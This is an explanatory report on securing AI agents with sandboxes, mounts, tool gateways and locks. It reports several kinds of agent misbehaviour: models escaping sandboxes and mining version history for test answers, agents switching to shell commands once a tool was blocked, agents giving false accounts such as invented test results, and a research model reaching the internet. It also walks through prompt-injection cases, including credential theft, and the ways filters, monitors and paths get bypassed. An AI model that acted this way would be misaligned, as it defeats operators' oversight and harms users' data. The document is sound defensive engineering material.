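# Sandboxed AI Agents with Mounted Files, a Tool Gateway and Concurrency Locks

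## The parts of the design and the path of one tool call

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to use as they choose, an agent can also run programs, change files and place orders with outside services, so its mistakes take effect directly. Developers therefore often confine it by running its code in an isolated environment, showing it only chosen files, routing its requests to outside services through a checkpoint, and setting rules for the files that several agents share.

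### The parts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, explains that to use a tool, the model only emits a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a function and supplies its arguments. Other code runs the function and sends the result back.

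A program called the harness handles this exchange. It sends the model the task and a description of the available tools, carries out the tool calls the model requests, adds the results to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

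Code that the model writes runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code can reach. Sandboxes range from restrictions on a single process to a complete virtual machine. The operator adds mounts to give the agent something to work on. A mount makes a folder or store from outside visible at a path inside the sandbox, with set access rights such as "read only". Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Its virtual machine gives the agent access to the workspace folder that the user selected and a settings folder, but nothing else on the user's computer.

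Some tools, such as a mail service or a company's ordering system, are outside the sandbox. Calls to them pass through a gateway, a service that authenticates, checks, forwards and records each call. The outside service usually requires a credential, a secret such as a token or key that proves the caller is allowed to use the service. The gateway can fetch the credential from a vault when a call needs it, so the secret never has to enter the sandbox.

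The last part is stored state, everything that outlasts a single step of the agent: workspace files, memory for later sessions, logs, credentials, policies and the records of who holds which lock. Where it is kept affects what survives a failure. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service that kept the harness, the sandbox and the session log (the append-only record of one run) in one container. When the container failed, the session was lost. The later design keeps the log outside both the harness and the sandbox, so a new harness can read it and resume from the last event. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model and can start another sandbox.

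### One edit and one order

Suppose two agents, A and B, work for the same wholesaler. Each has its own sandbox, but both sandboxes mount the same folder, which holds a stock file with the entry "100 units". Both agents can also use the gateway to call a tool named "orders", which sends the warehouse instructions to ship goods to a customer. A customer wants 30 units, so agent A has to change the stock file to 70 and place the order.

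The edit takes these steps:

1. The harness sends A's model the task, the conversation so far and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a call to read the stock file. The harness passes the call to the sandbox, a program there reads the file through the mount, and "100 units" comes back into the conversation.
3. The harness queries the model again. This time the model replies with a call to replace 100 with 70.
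4. The harness records the call in the session log and hands it to the sandbox. Anthropic's hosted service reduces this step to one interface, `execute(name, input) → string`: a tool name and an input go in, and a piece of text comes out.
5. Inside the sandbox, a program asks the operating system to open the file for writing. The request succeeds only if the mount grants write access.
6. The new figure lands in the shared folder, where B's next read will find it.
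7. The harness logs the result and adds it to A's conversation.

A model query runs between the read in step 2 and the write in step 5, so B has ample time to open the same file.

The order also begins with a call from the model, which specifies the "orders" tool, a product and a quantity of 30. The harness sends this call to the gateway instead of the sandbox. Many systems format the request according to the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a common standard for agents to discover and call tools on separate servers. The request contains a method ("tools/call"), the tool's name and its arguments. The July 2026 version also requires the method and the tool's name in the request's headers, so that a gateway can route the call without reading the body. Servers reject a request whose headers and body disagree, so a client cannot label a call as one thing and request another.

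The gateway then has to identify the caller. In Anthropic's hosted service, a proxy receives a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service. Neither the harness nor the code in the sandbox ever handles the credential. The ordering system books the shipment and replies. The gateway can inspect the reply before it enters the model's context, and the harness logs the reply.

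The sandbox is not involved in this. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. So even a flawless sandbox around A would not stop an order for 3,000 units. The edit and the order also take effect in different places, and nothing so far keeps the two consistent. If the order fails after the edit has gone through, the file shows 70 while the warehouse still has 100 units to sell.

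The sandbox and its mounts determine what an agent can reach, and the gateway determines what it can ask other systems to do. Locks determine when it may change a shared resource. A lock is a record that gives one agent the right to use a resource while other agents wait.

### Where harm comes from

Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm. The first is user misuse, in which a person directs the agent to do something damaging, either out of malice or because they do not understand the command. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company observes that better models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.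 The third is outside attackers, who may attack the surrounding software by conventional means or act through the model.

Most attacks through the model are prompt injections, in which text that reaches the model as content or as a request steers it towards an attacker's ends. Pirch and colleagues attribute the problem to data and instructions arriving in one stream, where current models cannot reliably separate them. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, describe the basic failure as treating a tool's output as a trusted instruction. For example, a supplier's delivery note in the wholesaler's shared folder could contain a sentence about placing a large order, and A might act on it.

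In the direct form, the text arrives as the user's own request. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step in the prompt was to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Defences inside the model check for actions the user doesn't want, but here the user had apparently asked for the transfer. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through network rules that block the transmission and file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach.

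Training makes prompt injection much harder. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Someone who can leave files in a folder that an agent reads every day is closer to the second situation. A boundary in the environment works whatever the cause of the problem. If the password to the ordering system never enters the sandbox, no careless user, inventive model or attacker can extract it from there.

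### Least privilege and the reference monitor

This kind of boundary rests on two of the eight design principles for shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The first, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. The second, fail-safe defaults, is that access should be denied unless it is explicitly permitted. People quickly notice a mistake in a list of permissions because it tends to block legitimate work, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps for years.

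For the wholesaler, least privilege means that A and B may write to the stock file and call the "orders" tool, while an agent that only compiles a weekly stock report may only read the file. But Anthropic warns that limiting a token narrowly still relies on an assumption about what the model cannot do with it, and that this assumption weakens as models improve. Its engineers chose to keep the tokens where the sandbox cannot reach them.

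Privileges on paper need something to enforce them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, addressed a problem of the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though any of them might be hostile and able to run programs of their own. The study's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of authorised kinds of access. Anderson pictures the list as a matrix, with those who act in the rows and the things they act upon in the columns. For the wholesaler it might look like this:

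| | Stock file | "orders" tool | Ordering-system credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | read, write | call | none |
| Agent B | read, write | call | none |
| Reporting agent | read | none | none |
| Gateway | none | forward calls | use |

Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that enforces such a matrix. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the mechanism can grant itself any access. It must always be invoked, because any programs that escape its checks become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in every case.

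The study describes a real system that fell short, the HIS 635 computer. A hardware register confined each program to its own area of memory, but to read or print anything, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Anderson also notes that the idea assumes the system has correctly identified its users, the hardware works, and other measures protect the premises and the communication lines.

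Many current agents fall short in a similar way. Pirch and colleagues studied open-source assistants like OpenClaw, which run on the user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. In many of them, the model, tools, memory and file access share one level of trust, and some security rules exist only as sentences in the model's instructions. The researchers tried 16 attacks on four such assistants, mostly in their recommended default settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three trials. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, and seven succeeded against IronClaw, a rival built mainly for security. Each of the four assistants was vulnerable to at least one attack. The study excludes hosted and managed coding agents, which have tighter boundaries, so its results are weak evidence about them.

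The "always invoked" requirement is the difficult one for agents. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor examining tool calls detects only the actions an agent declares, and a single declared action such as "run this script" may contain a hundred undeclared ones. *Kairos* therefore places its monitor at the host's input and output layer, which every event has to pass through. *Tether* (2026) likewise evaluates a command by its system calls, the requests a running program sends to the operating system, because a command's wording is a poor guide to its effects.

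*AgentBouncer* (2026) also intercepts system calls, but it asks a language model to decide any case its preset profile does not cover, and reuses the answer for the rest of the run. This is practical but conflicts with the older texts, because nobody can test a language model exhaustively, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards remembered permission checks, which become wrong when permissions change. *Agenra* (2026) follows Anderson more closely by checking tool calls with a small core whose functions have mathematical proofs. However, the core enforces only the rules it receives, so the proofs do not help if the policy omits a necessary rule.

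Neither idea was meant to prevent accidental collisions between well-behaved agents. Suppose B is handling a sale of 20 units while A handles its sale of 30. Both read a stock of 100, A writes 70, and then B writes 80, which erases A's change. The correct figure is 50. This is called a lost update. The matrix permits both reads and both writes, so even a perfect monitor would allow all four. Saltzer and Schroeder divide security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, and B's write is none of these, because B was authorised to make it. They do give a relevant principle, least common mechanism, which is to minimise what users share, and they single out shared variables as a risk. But A and B sell the same stock and need the same number. Cutting their rights further would stop them working, so the protection has to come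 from rules about timing. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes both kinds of protection for a store that several agents use, with different access rights for different agents and a guarantee that agents working at the same time will not overwrite one another.

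## How the execution environment is isolated

When agent A edits the stock file, the program making the change runs on a physical computer, the host, which may also hold the user's private documents or other customers' sandboxes. Code inside a sandbox always shares something with the host, and a flaw in the shared part may let the code escape. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every program's requests to open files, start other programs and use the network.

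### Four kinds of isolation

The lightest kind, a process sandbox, runs a program directly under the host's kernel but restricts what it can do. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt mechanism checks a program's requests against a profile of permitted actions. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap gives the program a private view of the file system that contains only chosen folders, and a kernel feature called Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to files outside a list. The restrictions have to cover every program that the first one starts, because a single command to run a test suite may launch dozens. Claude Code uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, and Anthropic states in its documentation that all child processes inherit the same limits.

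A container combines three features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give a group of programs its own file tree, process list and network connections. Control groups limit how much processor time and memory the group can use. A system-call filter, seccomp, blocks kinds of kernel requests that the programs don't need. Bubblewrap also uses namespaces, but in practice it runs programs with the host's tools and libraries, while a container has its own in a packaged file system called an image. All the containers on a machine still share the same kernel.

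gVisor narrows that shared path. It is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in gVisor therefore lands in a process with few rights, and needs another flaw to get further. The drawback is that gVisor has to reproduce Linux's behaviour, so some programs that depend on unusual kernel features fail, and those that make many system calls run more slowly.

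A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, which is supplied by host software called the hypervisor. Code that gains full administrator rights inside the guest (the system within the virtual machine) controls only the guest, unless it also exploits a flaw in the hypervisor or the processor. Starting a virtual machine requires booting an operating system, but Amazon's Firecracker makes this faster by leaving out most of the simulated hardware.

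| Kind | Shared with the host | Typical start-up | Compatibility | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, installed programs, permitted files | Milliseconds | Runs the user's own tools, but each operating system needs a different mechanism | The user's files, or the whole host if the flaw is in the kernel |
| Container | Kernel | Under a second once the image is on the host | Runs Linux programs that the image contains | The host and every container on it |
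| gVisor container | Kernel, through a limited set of requests | Close to an ordinary container | Runs most Linux programs, some of them slowly | gVisor's own process, then the host if there is a second flaw |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | A fraction of a second for a minimal system, many seconds for a full one | Runs nearly anything written for the guest's operating system | The host and its other virtual machines |

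None of these boundaries protects the files the operator mounts inside them. Anthropic warns users that any sandbox with a writable project folder still lets the agent modify the code in that folder. A virtual machine around agent A would keep it away from the wholesaler's payroll records as long as nobody mounted them, but A could still write any number into the stock file.

### Three products and their users

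Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of three products. It recommends basing the strength of the boundary on how well the typical user can judge what the agent is about to do.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. No code runs on the user's computer, so an error can do little damage there, but Claude also cannot open the user's files. The main risk is to Anthropic's infrastructure and to other customers, so the work before launch was mostly conventional security, such as configuring the network and authenticating internal services to each other. gVisor and seccomp had withstood years of attacks by capable adversaries, so the reviewers concentrated on the newer software that Anthropic had built around them.

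That choice fits Anthropic's later finding that, across its products, the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp held up, while a network proxy it had built itself failed. This is one company's account of the flaws it knows about, and Anthropic does not specify which kind of sandbox Claude broke out of in the cases it mentions. Still, the account is a good reason to prefer widely used isolation software to a home-made substitute.

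Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine because it needs the developer's files, tools and network to be useful. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask permission to write a file, run a shell command or use the network. Most of its users can read shell commands, so they could judge these requests. But within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people paid less attention to each request as they had to answer more of them. The company then added the process sandbox. Inside it, the agent can read files and write within the workspace without asking, and has no network access by default.

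This sandbox is part of a larger program and covers only the shell commands that Claude runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the host. To cover these as well, users can run the whole Claude Code process inside a container or inside a separate sandbox runtime that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions. Another gap is that a trusted process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the restrictions. Anthropic points out that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command without them.

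A boundary also has to be in place before the agent program processes untrusted material. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by delaying the processing until after the user consented. A sandbox that starts with the agent's first command would not have contained the harmful code, which ran while the program was still loading its settings.

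Cowork serves office workers, who should not be expected to evaluate shell commands. Anthropic therefore isolates it with a Linux virtual machine, a boundary that does not depend on the user's judgement. The virtual machine runs on Apple's virtualization software on a Mac and on Microsoft's on Windows. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the guest's kernel, so they would survive even if the agent gained full control of the guest. The other four depend on that kernel, and Anthropic kept them minimal because the outer layers provide most of the isolation. A compromised agent could still damage the mounted workspace, within the limits of the access mode the user chose for that workspace.

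### What the approval figures measure

People who argue for sandboxing often cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and that the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%.

The 93% approval rate alone does not show that people were careless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them, and a user who clicks "allow" without reading would approve 100%. Telling these users apart requires knowing the share of harmful requests each approves, which Anthropic does not report. Its claim that attention declines with repetition is plausible, but the approval rate only weakly supports it.

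In Anthropic's internal use, users see 16 prompts for every 100 they would otherwise have seen. The actions behind the other 84 run without anyone's approval, inside a boundary that limits the damage they can do. Whether this is safer overall depends on how tight the boundary is and how people handle the remaining prompts, which are probably riskier on average because many are requests to go beyond the boundary. Users may read these prompts more carefully now that there are fewer, but the figures don't measure this.

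Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Supervising by interruption requires them to notice when the agent is going off course, which becomes harder as agents write longer scripts and people run several agents at once.

Another way to reduce prompts is to let a second model answer them. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier that blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends it as an additional layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. Auto mode appeals partly because it is convenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Some users instead turn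 off all permission prompts, which the company calls unsafe in most situations.

### Where the harness runs

The harness can run inside the sandbox with the agent's code or outside it. Anthropic first used a single container for its hosted service, Managed Agents, which let the harness edit files directly and spared the engineers from designing interfaces between separate services.

The design had three disadvantages. When something went wrong, engineers could not tell from outside whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a lost network packet or a dead container. Finding out meant opening a command line inside the container, which often held user data, so in practice Anthropic could not debug it. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their own private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Code written by the model also ran alongside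 the service's credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without restrictions.

In the later design, which separates the harness, the sandbox and the session log, `execute` carries tool calls to the sandbox, and two other small interfaces start new parts:

- `provision({resources})` builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe.
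- `wake(sessionId)` starts a new harness for an existing session. The harness then fetches the log with `getSession(id)`.

If agent A's container fails while A is changing the stock file and the model tries again, `provision` supplies a fresh container with the shared folder mounted as before. But the error from the failed call does not show whether the new figure reached the folder before the failure, so A has to read the file again before repeating the change.

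Separation also made the service respond faster. In the old design, every session had to wait for a container to start and copy the project's code before the model could produce anything, even if the session never used the sandbox. Now the model can start as soon as the harness has read the pending events from the log. The median wait for the first token of the reply fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by over 90%.

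These percentages measure how long users wait for a reply to begin, and a task that needs the sandbox still has to wait for it at some point. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the sandbox now starts while the model is reasoning, which hides some of that wait, and the service saves the state of idle containers so that work can resume later. Because the sandbox no longer has to run alongside the harness, customers can also run it on their own infrastructure and keep the agent's code and files there.

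Cowork moved its harness out of the sandbox for a different reason. Originally the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if it failed to start, the application froze and the user had no agent to help repair it. With the harness on the host, Claude can still respond and help find the fault. Anthropic judges that the move has minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls file and network access for any code the agent runs.

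The original arrangement did have one security advantage. Nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to run unrestricted commands, so an attacker had nothing there to trick into running one. A harness on the host could remove that advantage if it had a way to run the model's commands there. It also reads the model's output and the tools' results, which may contain hostile text, so a bug in how it handles them would expose the host directly. In Anderson's terms, the harness is now part of the mechanism that must be tamper-proof.

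Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the tool programs installed on the user's computer, out of Cowork's virtual machine. They were hard to audit inside it and tended to break when the virtual machine changed, and some needed access to other programs on the host, such as databases. They now run like any other software the user has chosen to install, and administrators decide which ones to allow. The virtual machine therefore does not protect against a harmful local MCP server.

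Jing and colleagues found that several other research designs also move towards separating the model from the components that carry out actions. The security case for this separation still rests mostly on the structural argument about credentials, because Anthropic's measurements cover speed, not how often attacks succeed against each layout.

### Network access and visibility

Most agents that only edit files do not need the internet, so the safest starting point is to deny all connections except those the task requires. Programs in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a local socket (a channel between programs on the same machine) that leads to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested hostname against a list of permitted ones.

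This default matters more because the sandbox allows broad read access. A program that can read a password file but cannot contact anyone has no direct way to send the password to an attacker. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can restrict where data goes but cannot inspect the data. A permitted site that accepts uploads can therefore also receive stolen files. The wholesaler can avoid most of this problem because A and B place their orders through the gateway, so their sandboxes need no internet access.

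The same isolation can hinder security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch running programs for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. It detects a single hypervisor process, but not which files the agent opens or which programs it starts. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. A process sandbox avoids the problem because its programs remain ordinary processes on the host.

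OpenAI blocks its frontier models' internet access during training and monitors the models themselves. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out its current rules. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, frontier models now train without live internet access, behind three layers. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through these layers, and it monitors all output from frontier models. If the monitors detect that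 a model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts the security staff and stops the job.

The stopping mechanism is a separate system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how it connects to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a person or an automatic rule deciding to intervene. It works in the infrastructure that serves the model, so researchers don't have to build a stop button into their own programs. If Control Room itself fails, output stops too, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The 35 seconds do not include the time monitors take to notice a problem, and an agent can make several tool calls in half a minute.

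OpenAI applies these rules during research because it does not think training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm. When employees later use a model in their daily work, it is no longer isolated and can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company describes the move to internal use as a major change in risk.

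### Sharing one machine among many sandboxes

Isolation also has to stop one agent from using up resources others need. Without limits, a faulty script in A's sandbox could fill the host's memory and halt B's work, even if A could not read any of B's files. Control groups prevent this by capping each sandbox's processor time and memory. But a cap does not guarantee that the capacity will be free when the sandbox needs it, and reserving the full amount for every sandbox is expensive.

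*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of strict reservation, which sets aside each sandbox's full processor and memory limit. The test machine had 56 processor cores and 112 GiB of memory available for sandboxes. In AlgoTune, a benchmark where agents try to make algorithms run faster, each sandbox had a limit of 8 cores and 16 GB, so only seven could run at once. Most of the reserved capacity sits idle while agents wait for the model. On a set of scientific tasks, strict reservation used an average of 23% of the processor capacity over six hours. As models become cheaper, sandboxes also make up a larger share of the total cost. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, processors and memory accounted for 16% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol and 74% with GPT-6 Luna.

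The obvious remedy is overcommitment, which means admitting more sandboxes than the machine could serve if all of them were busy. This can distort results when many are busy at once. An AlgoTune agent times several versions of a program and keeps the fastest, so a crowded machine can make a good version look slow. Li and colleagues rescored identical final solutions under different conditions. Overcommitment changed the scores by an average of 77%, with enormous variation between tasks, while rescoring under strict reservation changed them by about 1%.

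TideSand, their alternative, takes advantage of the pauses in an agent's loop. A proxy between the sandbox and the model holds back any reply that contains a demanding tool call until the host has room for it. To the agent, this is indistinguishable from a slow model, and the tool runs at full speed once it starts. For processor use, the rule is

*U + P + r ≤ 0.7 C*

where *C* is the number of cores, *U* is the number in use, *P* is the part of recently admitted calls' reservations that does not yet appear in the measurements, and *r* is the reservation for the new call, which TideSand estimates from the sandbox's recent calls. On a host with 50 cores, the total may not exceed 35. If 25 are in use and 4 more are pending, a call that needs 8 has to wait, because 37 is over the limit, while a call that needs 5 can start. A similar rule covers the traffic between processor and memory.

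When memory runs short, TideSand moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk and restores it before their next tool call. To handle sudden peaks, it checkpoints some sandboxes before demanding calls. If the host stays overloaded for three seconds, TideSand stops some of those calls, returns their sandboxes to the checkpoint and runs the calls again later. It stopped and reran fewer than 0.5% of calls.

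With these methods, the machine completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as under strict reservation, and the calls' running times were about as accurate. AlgoTune scores changed by 4% on average, compared with 77% under overcommitment. The comparisons used recorded agent runs on one type of server, so the size of the gain may differ elsewhere. They also covered only performance, and denser packing weakens security. Li and colleagues used ordinary containers, so a single kernel flaw would expose more sandboxes when more share a host. Their design could run on small virtual machines instead, if these support the same operations.

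Rerunning a call is harmless only if the checkpoint covers everything the call changed. TideSand's checkpoints include a sandbox's processes and the container's own writable files, but not folders mounted from outside. Suppose a script in A's sandbox subtracts 30 from the shared stock file, lowering it from 100 to 70, and TideSand then rolls the sandbox back. The file still contains 70, so the script writes 40 when it runs again.

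## How files are mounted and how changes are undone

TideSand's checkpoint doesn't include the stock file because the file is always outside the sandbox. The mount attaches an outside folder to a point in the sandbox's file tree. Suppose the host keeps the stock file in `/srv/stock` and the operator mounts that folder at `/work` in A's sandbox. When a program in the sandbox opens `/work/stock.txt`, the kernel follows the path one name at a time and, at `/work`, continues into the host's `/srv/stock`. Nothing is copied, so B can read a new figure as soon as A writes it. The host's payroll folder doesn't appear anywhere in A's tree, so A's code has no path to it.

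A mount can also be backed by an object store, a service that saves and replaces whole files, instead of a folder. In the mount that MinIO's *How memory works* describes, a program that opens a file for writing gets a local working copy. The mount uploads that copy in one indivisible step when the program saves or closes the file. B can therefore never read a half-written stock file, but B will keep reading 100 until A's program saves or closes the file.

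Each mount has an access mode. Anthropic's Cowork offers three: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third mode is possible because an operating system can treat writing and deleting as separate rights. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* lists them as separate permissions. In this mode, a program can't delete the stock file, but it can still empty it or fill it with nonsense.

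### Resolving a path before checking it

When a sandbox has its own file tree, code inside it can do little with a misleading path, because the kernel looks the path up in that tree. Misleading paths are a greater risk when a program outside the sandbox opens files for the agent. Such a program, for example a harness's file tool or an MCP file server, may have much broader permissions than the agent, and often only its own check keeps the agent inside the permitted folder.

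A program that checks only whether a path's text starts with `/srv/stock` can approve paths that lead outside that permitted folder. The name `..` means "one folder up", so `/srv/stock/../payroll` passes the check but leads to the payroll folder. A symbolic link, or symlink, is an entry that redirects to another path, so the path of a link inside the stock folder can also pass the check and lead to payroll. The program will also approve `/srv/stock-archive`, a different folder whose name starts with the same letters.

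The fix is to resolve the path before checking it. The program follows every link and `..` to find the file's real location, then compares that location with the permitted folder, name by name. Anthropic warns that Cowork's mounts depend on this order.

Experienced developers have failed to keep file access within permitted folders. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, the reference MCP file server let symlinks inside permitted folders reach files elsewhere until a release in July 2025. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) examined 24 confirmed flaws in MCP software disclosed up to February 2026. Five were failures to keep a path within bounds, including a critical one in Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git, which did not fully check the repository's path. These 24 publicly disclosed flaws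 don't establish how common the mistake is among MCP servers in general, but they do show that it reached official software that many people install.

Even after a path is resolved and checked, another program can replace a harmless folder with a link before the file is opened. Claude Code reduces this risk by checking again when it opens the file. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule allowing access applies only if both the requested path and the real location match it, while a rule denying access applies if either does.

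Linux can close the gap by checking the path and opening the file in one operation. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes an option for opening files called `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. The program names a folder, and the kernel refuses to open anything if any step of the path leaves that folder. If files are being moved during the lookup and the kernel cannot rule out an escape, it returns an error and the program may try again. A stricter option refuses all symlinks, but the manual advises against using it everywhere because so many people rely on symlinks.

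### 290 reports of damaged, deleted and leaked files

Correct path checks keep an agent within its permitted files, but much of the harm that agents do is to files they had permission to use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of this. ("YOLO mode" is a popular name for running an agent with its permission prompts turned off.) The researchers gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from software projects' issue pages. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

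Of the 290, 158 describe harm that occurred and 49 demonstrate an attack. The other 83 describe a weakness without showing damage, so the figures on impact come from the first two groups, leaving out cases where a report doesn't give the relevant detail:

- Unwanted writing, such as replacing a file's contents with placeholders, accounts for 44% of cases, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. A mount mode that forbids only deletion would leave the largest group untouched.
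- In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files, the user's other files or secrets.
- In 40% of cases with a known outcome, some or all of the data was gone for good. Another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.
- In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results.

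People post about disasters more readily than about small mishaps, and popular products attract more reports, so these reports do not show how often agents damage files or how the products compare. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this is known, but that figure is biased upward because harm that nobody notices is seldom reported. The finding about agents is more reliable, since it concerns what they did after damage that somebody else had found, and it means that an operator cannot count on the agent to report damage.

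The causes overlap, with the model contributing to 168 of the 290 reports, the harness to 218 and the user's review of requests to 105. In the largest group of model failures, the agent took an action that didn't match the request, such as deleting files it was supposed to rename. In another 28 reports, the harness had dropped an instruction when it shortened the conversation to save space. A model that followed instructions more reliably would not fix that, because it would no longer have the instruction. Only 21 reports involve prompt injection, though successful data thefts are easy to miss.

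### Rules on tools, commands and effects

Zhong and colleagues compared the protections in six products as of spring 2026. Harnesses give a model built-in tools for common jobs such as reading and editing a file, plus a shell tool that runs any command. Most harnesses protect the built-in tools and the shell tool differently.

| Product | Built-in tools inside the project | Built-in tools outside the project | Default rules on shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
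|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, refuse to write | 120 | On, can fall back to running without it |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, can fall back to running without it |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 | Optional |

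The rules on built-in tools work as intended because the harness carries out those operations and can block them, but the rules don't restrict shell commands. If the wholesaler's operator forbids the reporting agent to use the editing tool on the stock file but mounts the folder with write access, the agent can still change the figure with a one-line shell command. Seventy-seven of the reports involve this loophole, and in many of them the agent tried the shell after the built-in tool was blocked.

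Harnesses therefore also filter the text of shell commands, and 52 reports show how this fails. Different commands can have the same effect, so blocking the usual command for deleting a file does not block a Python script that deletes it. *Kairos* points out that a single command can also hide many effects. For example, a routine-looking build command may run scripts that came with somebody else's code. Users have the same difficulty when a permission prompt shows only the command.

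Anthropic acknowledges these limits in its own product. Claude Code now applies its file rules to shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, which prints a file, but not to a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic writes in the documentation that a rule on command text "isn't a security boundary around the program", and refers users to the sandbox for one.

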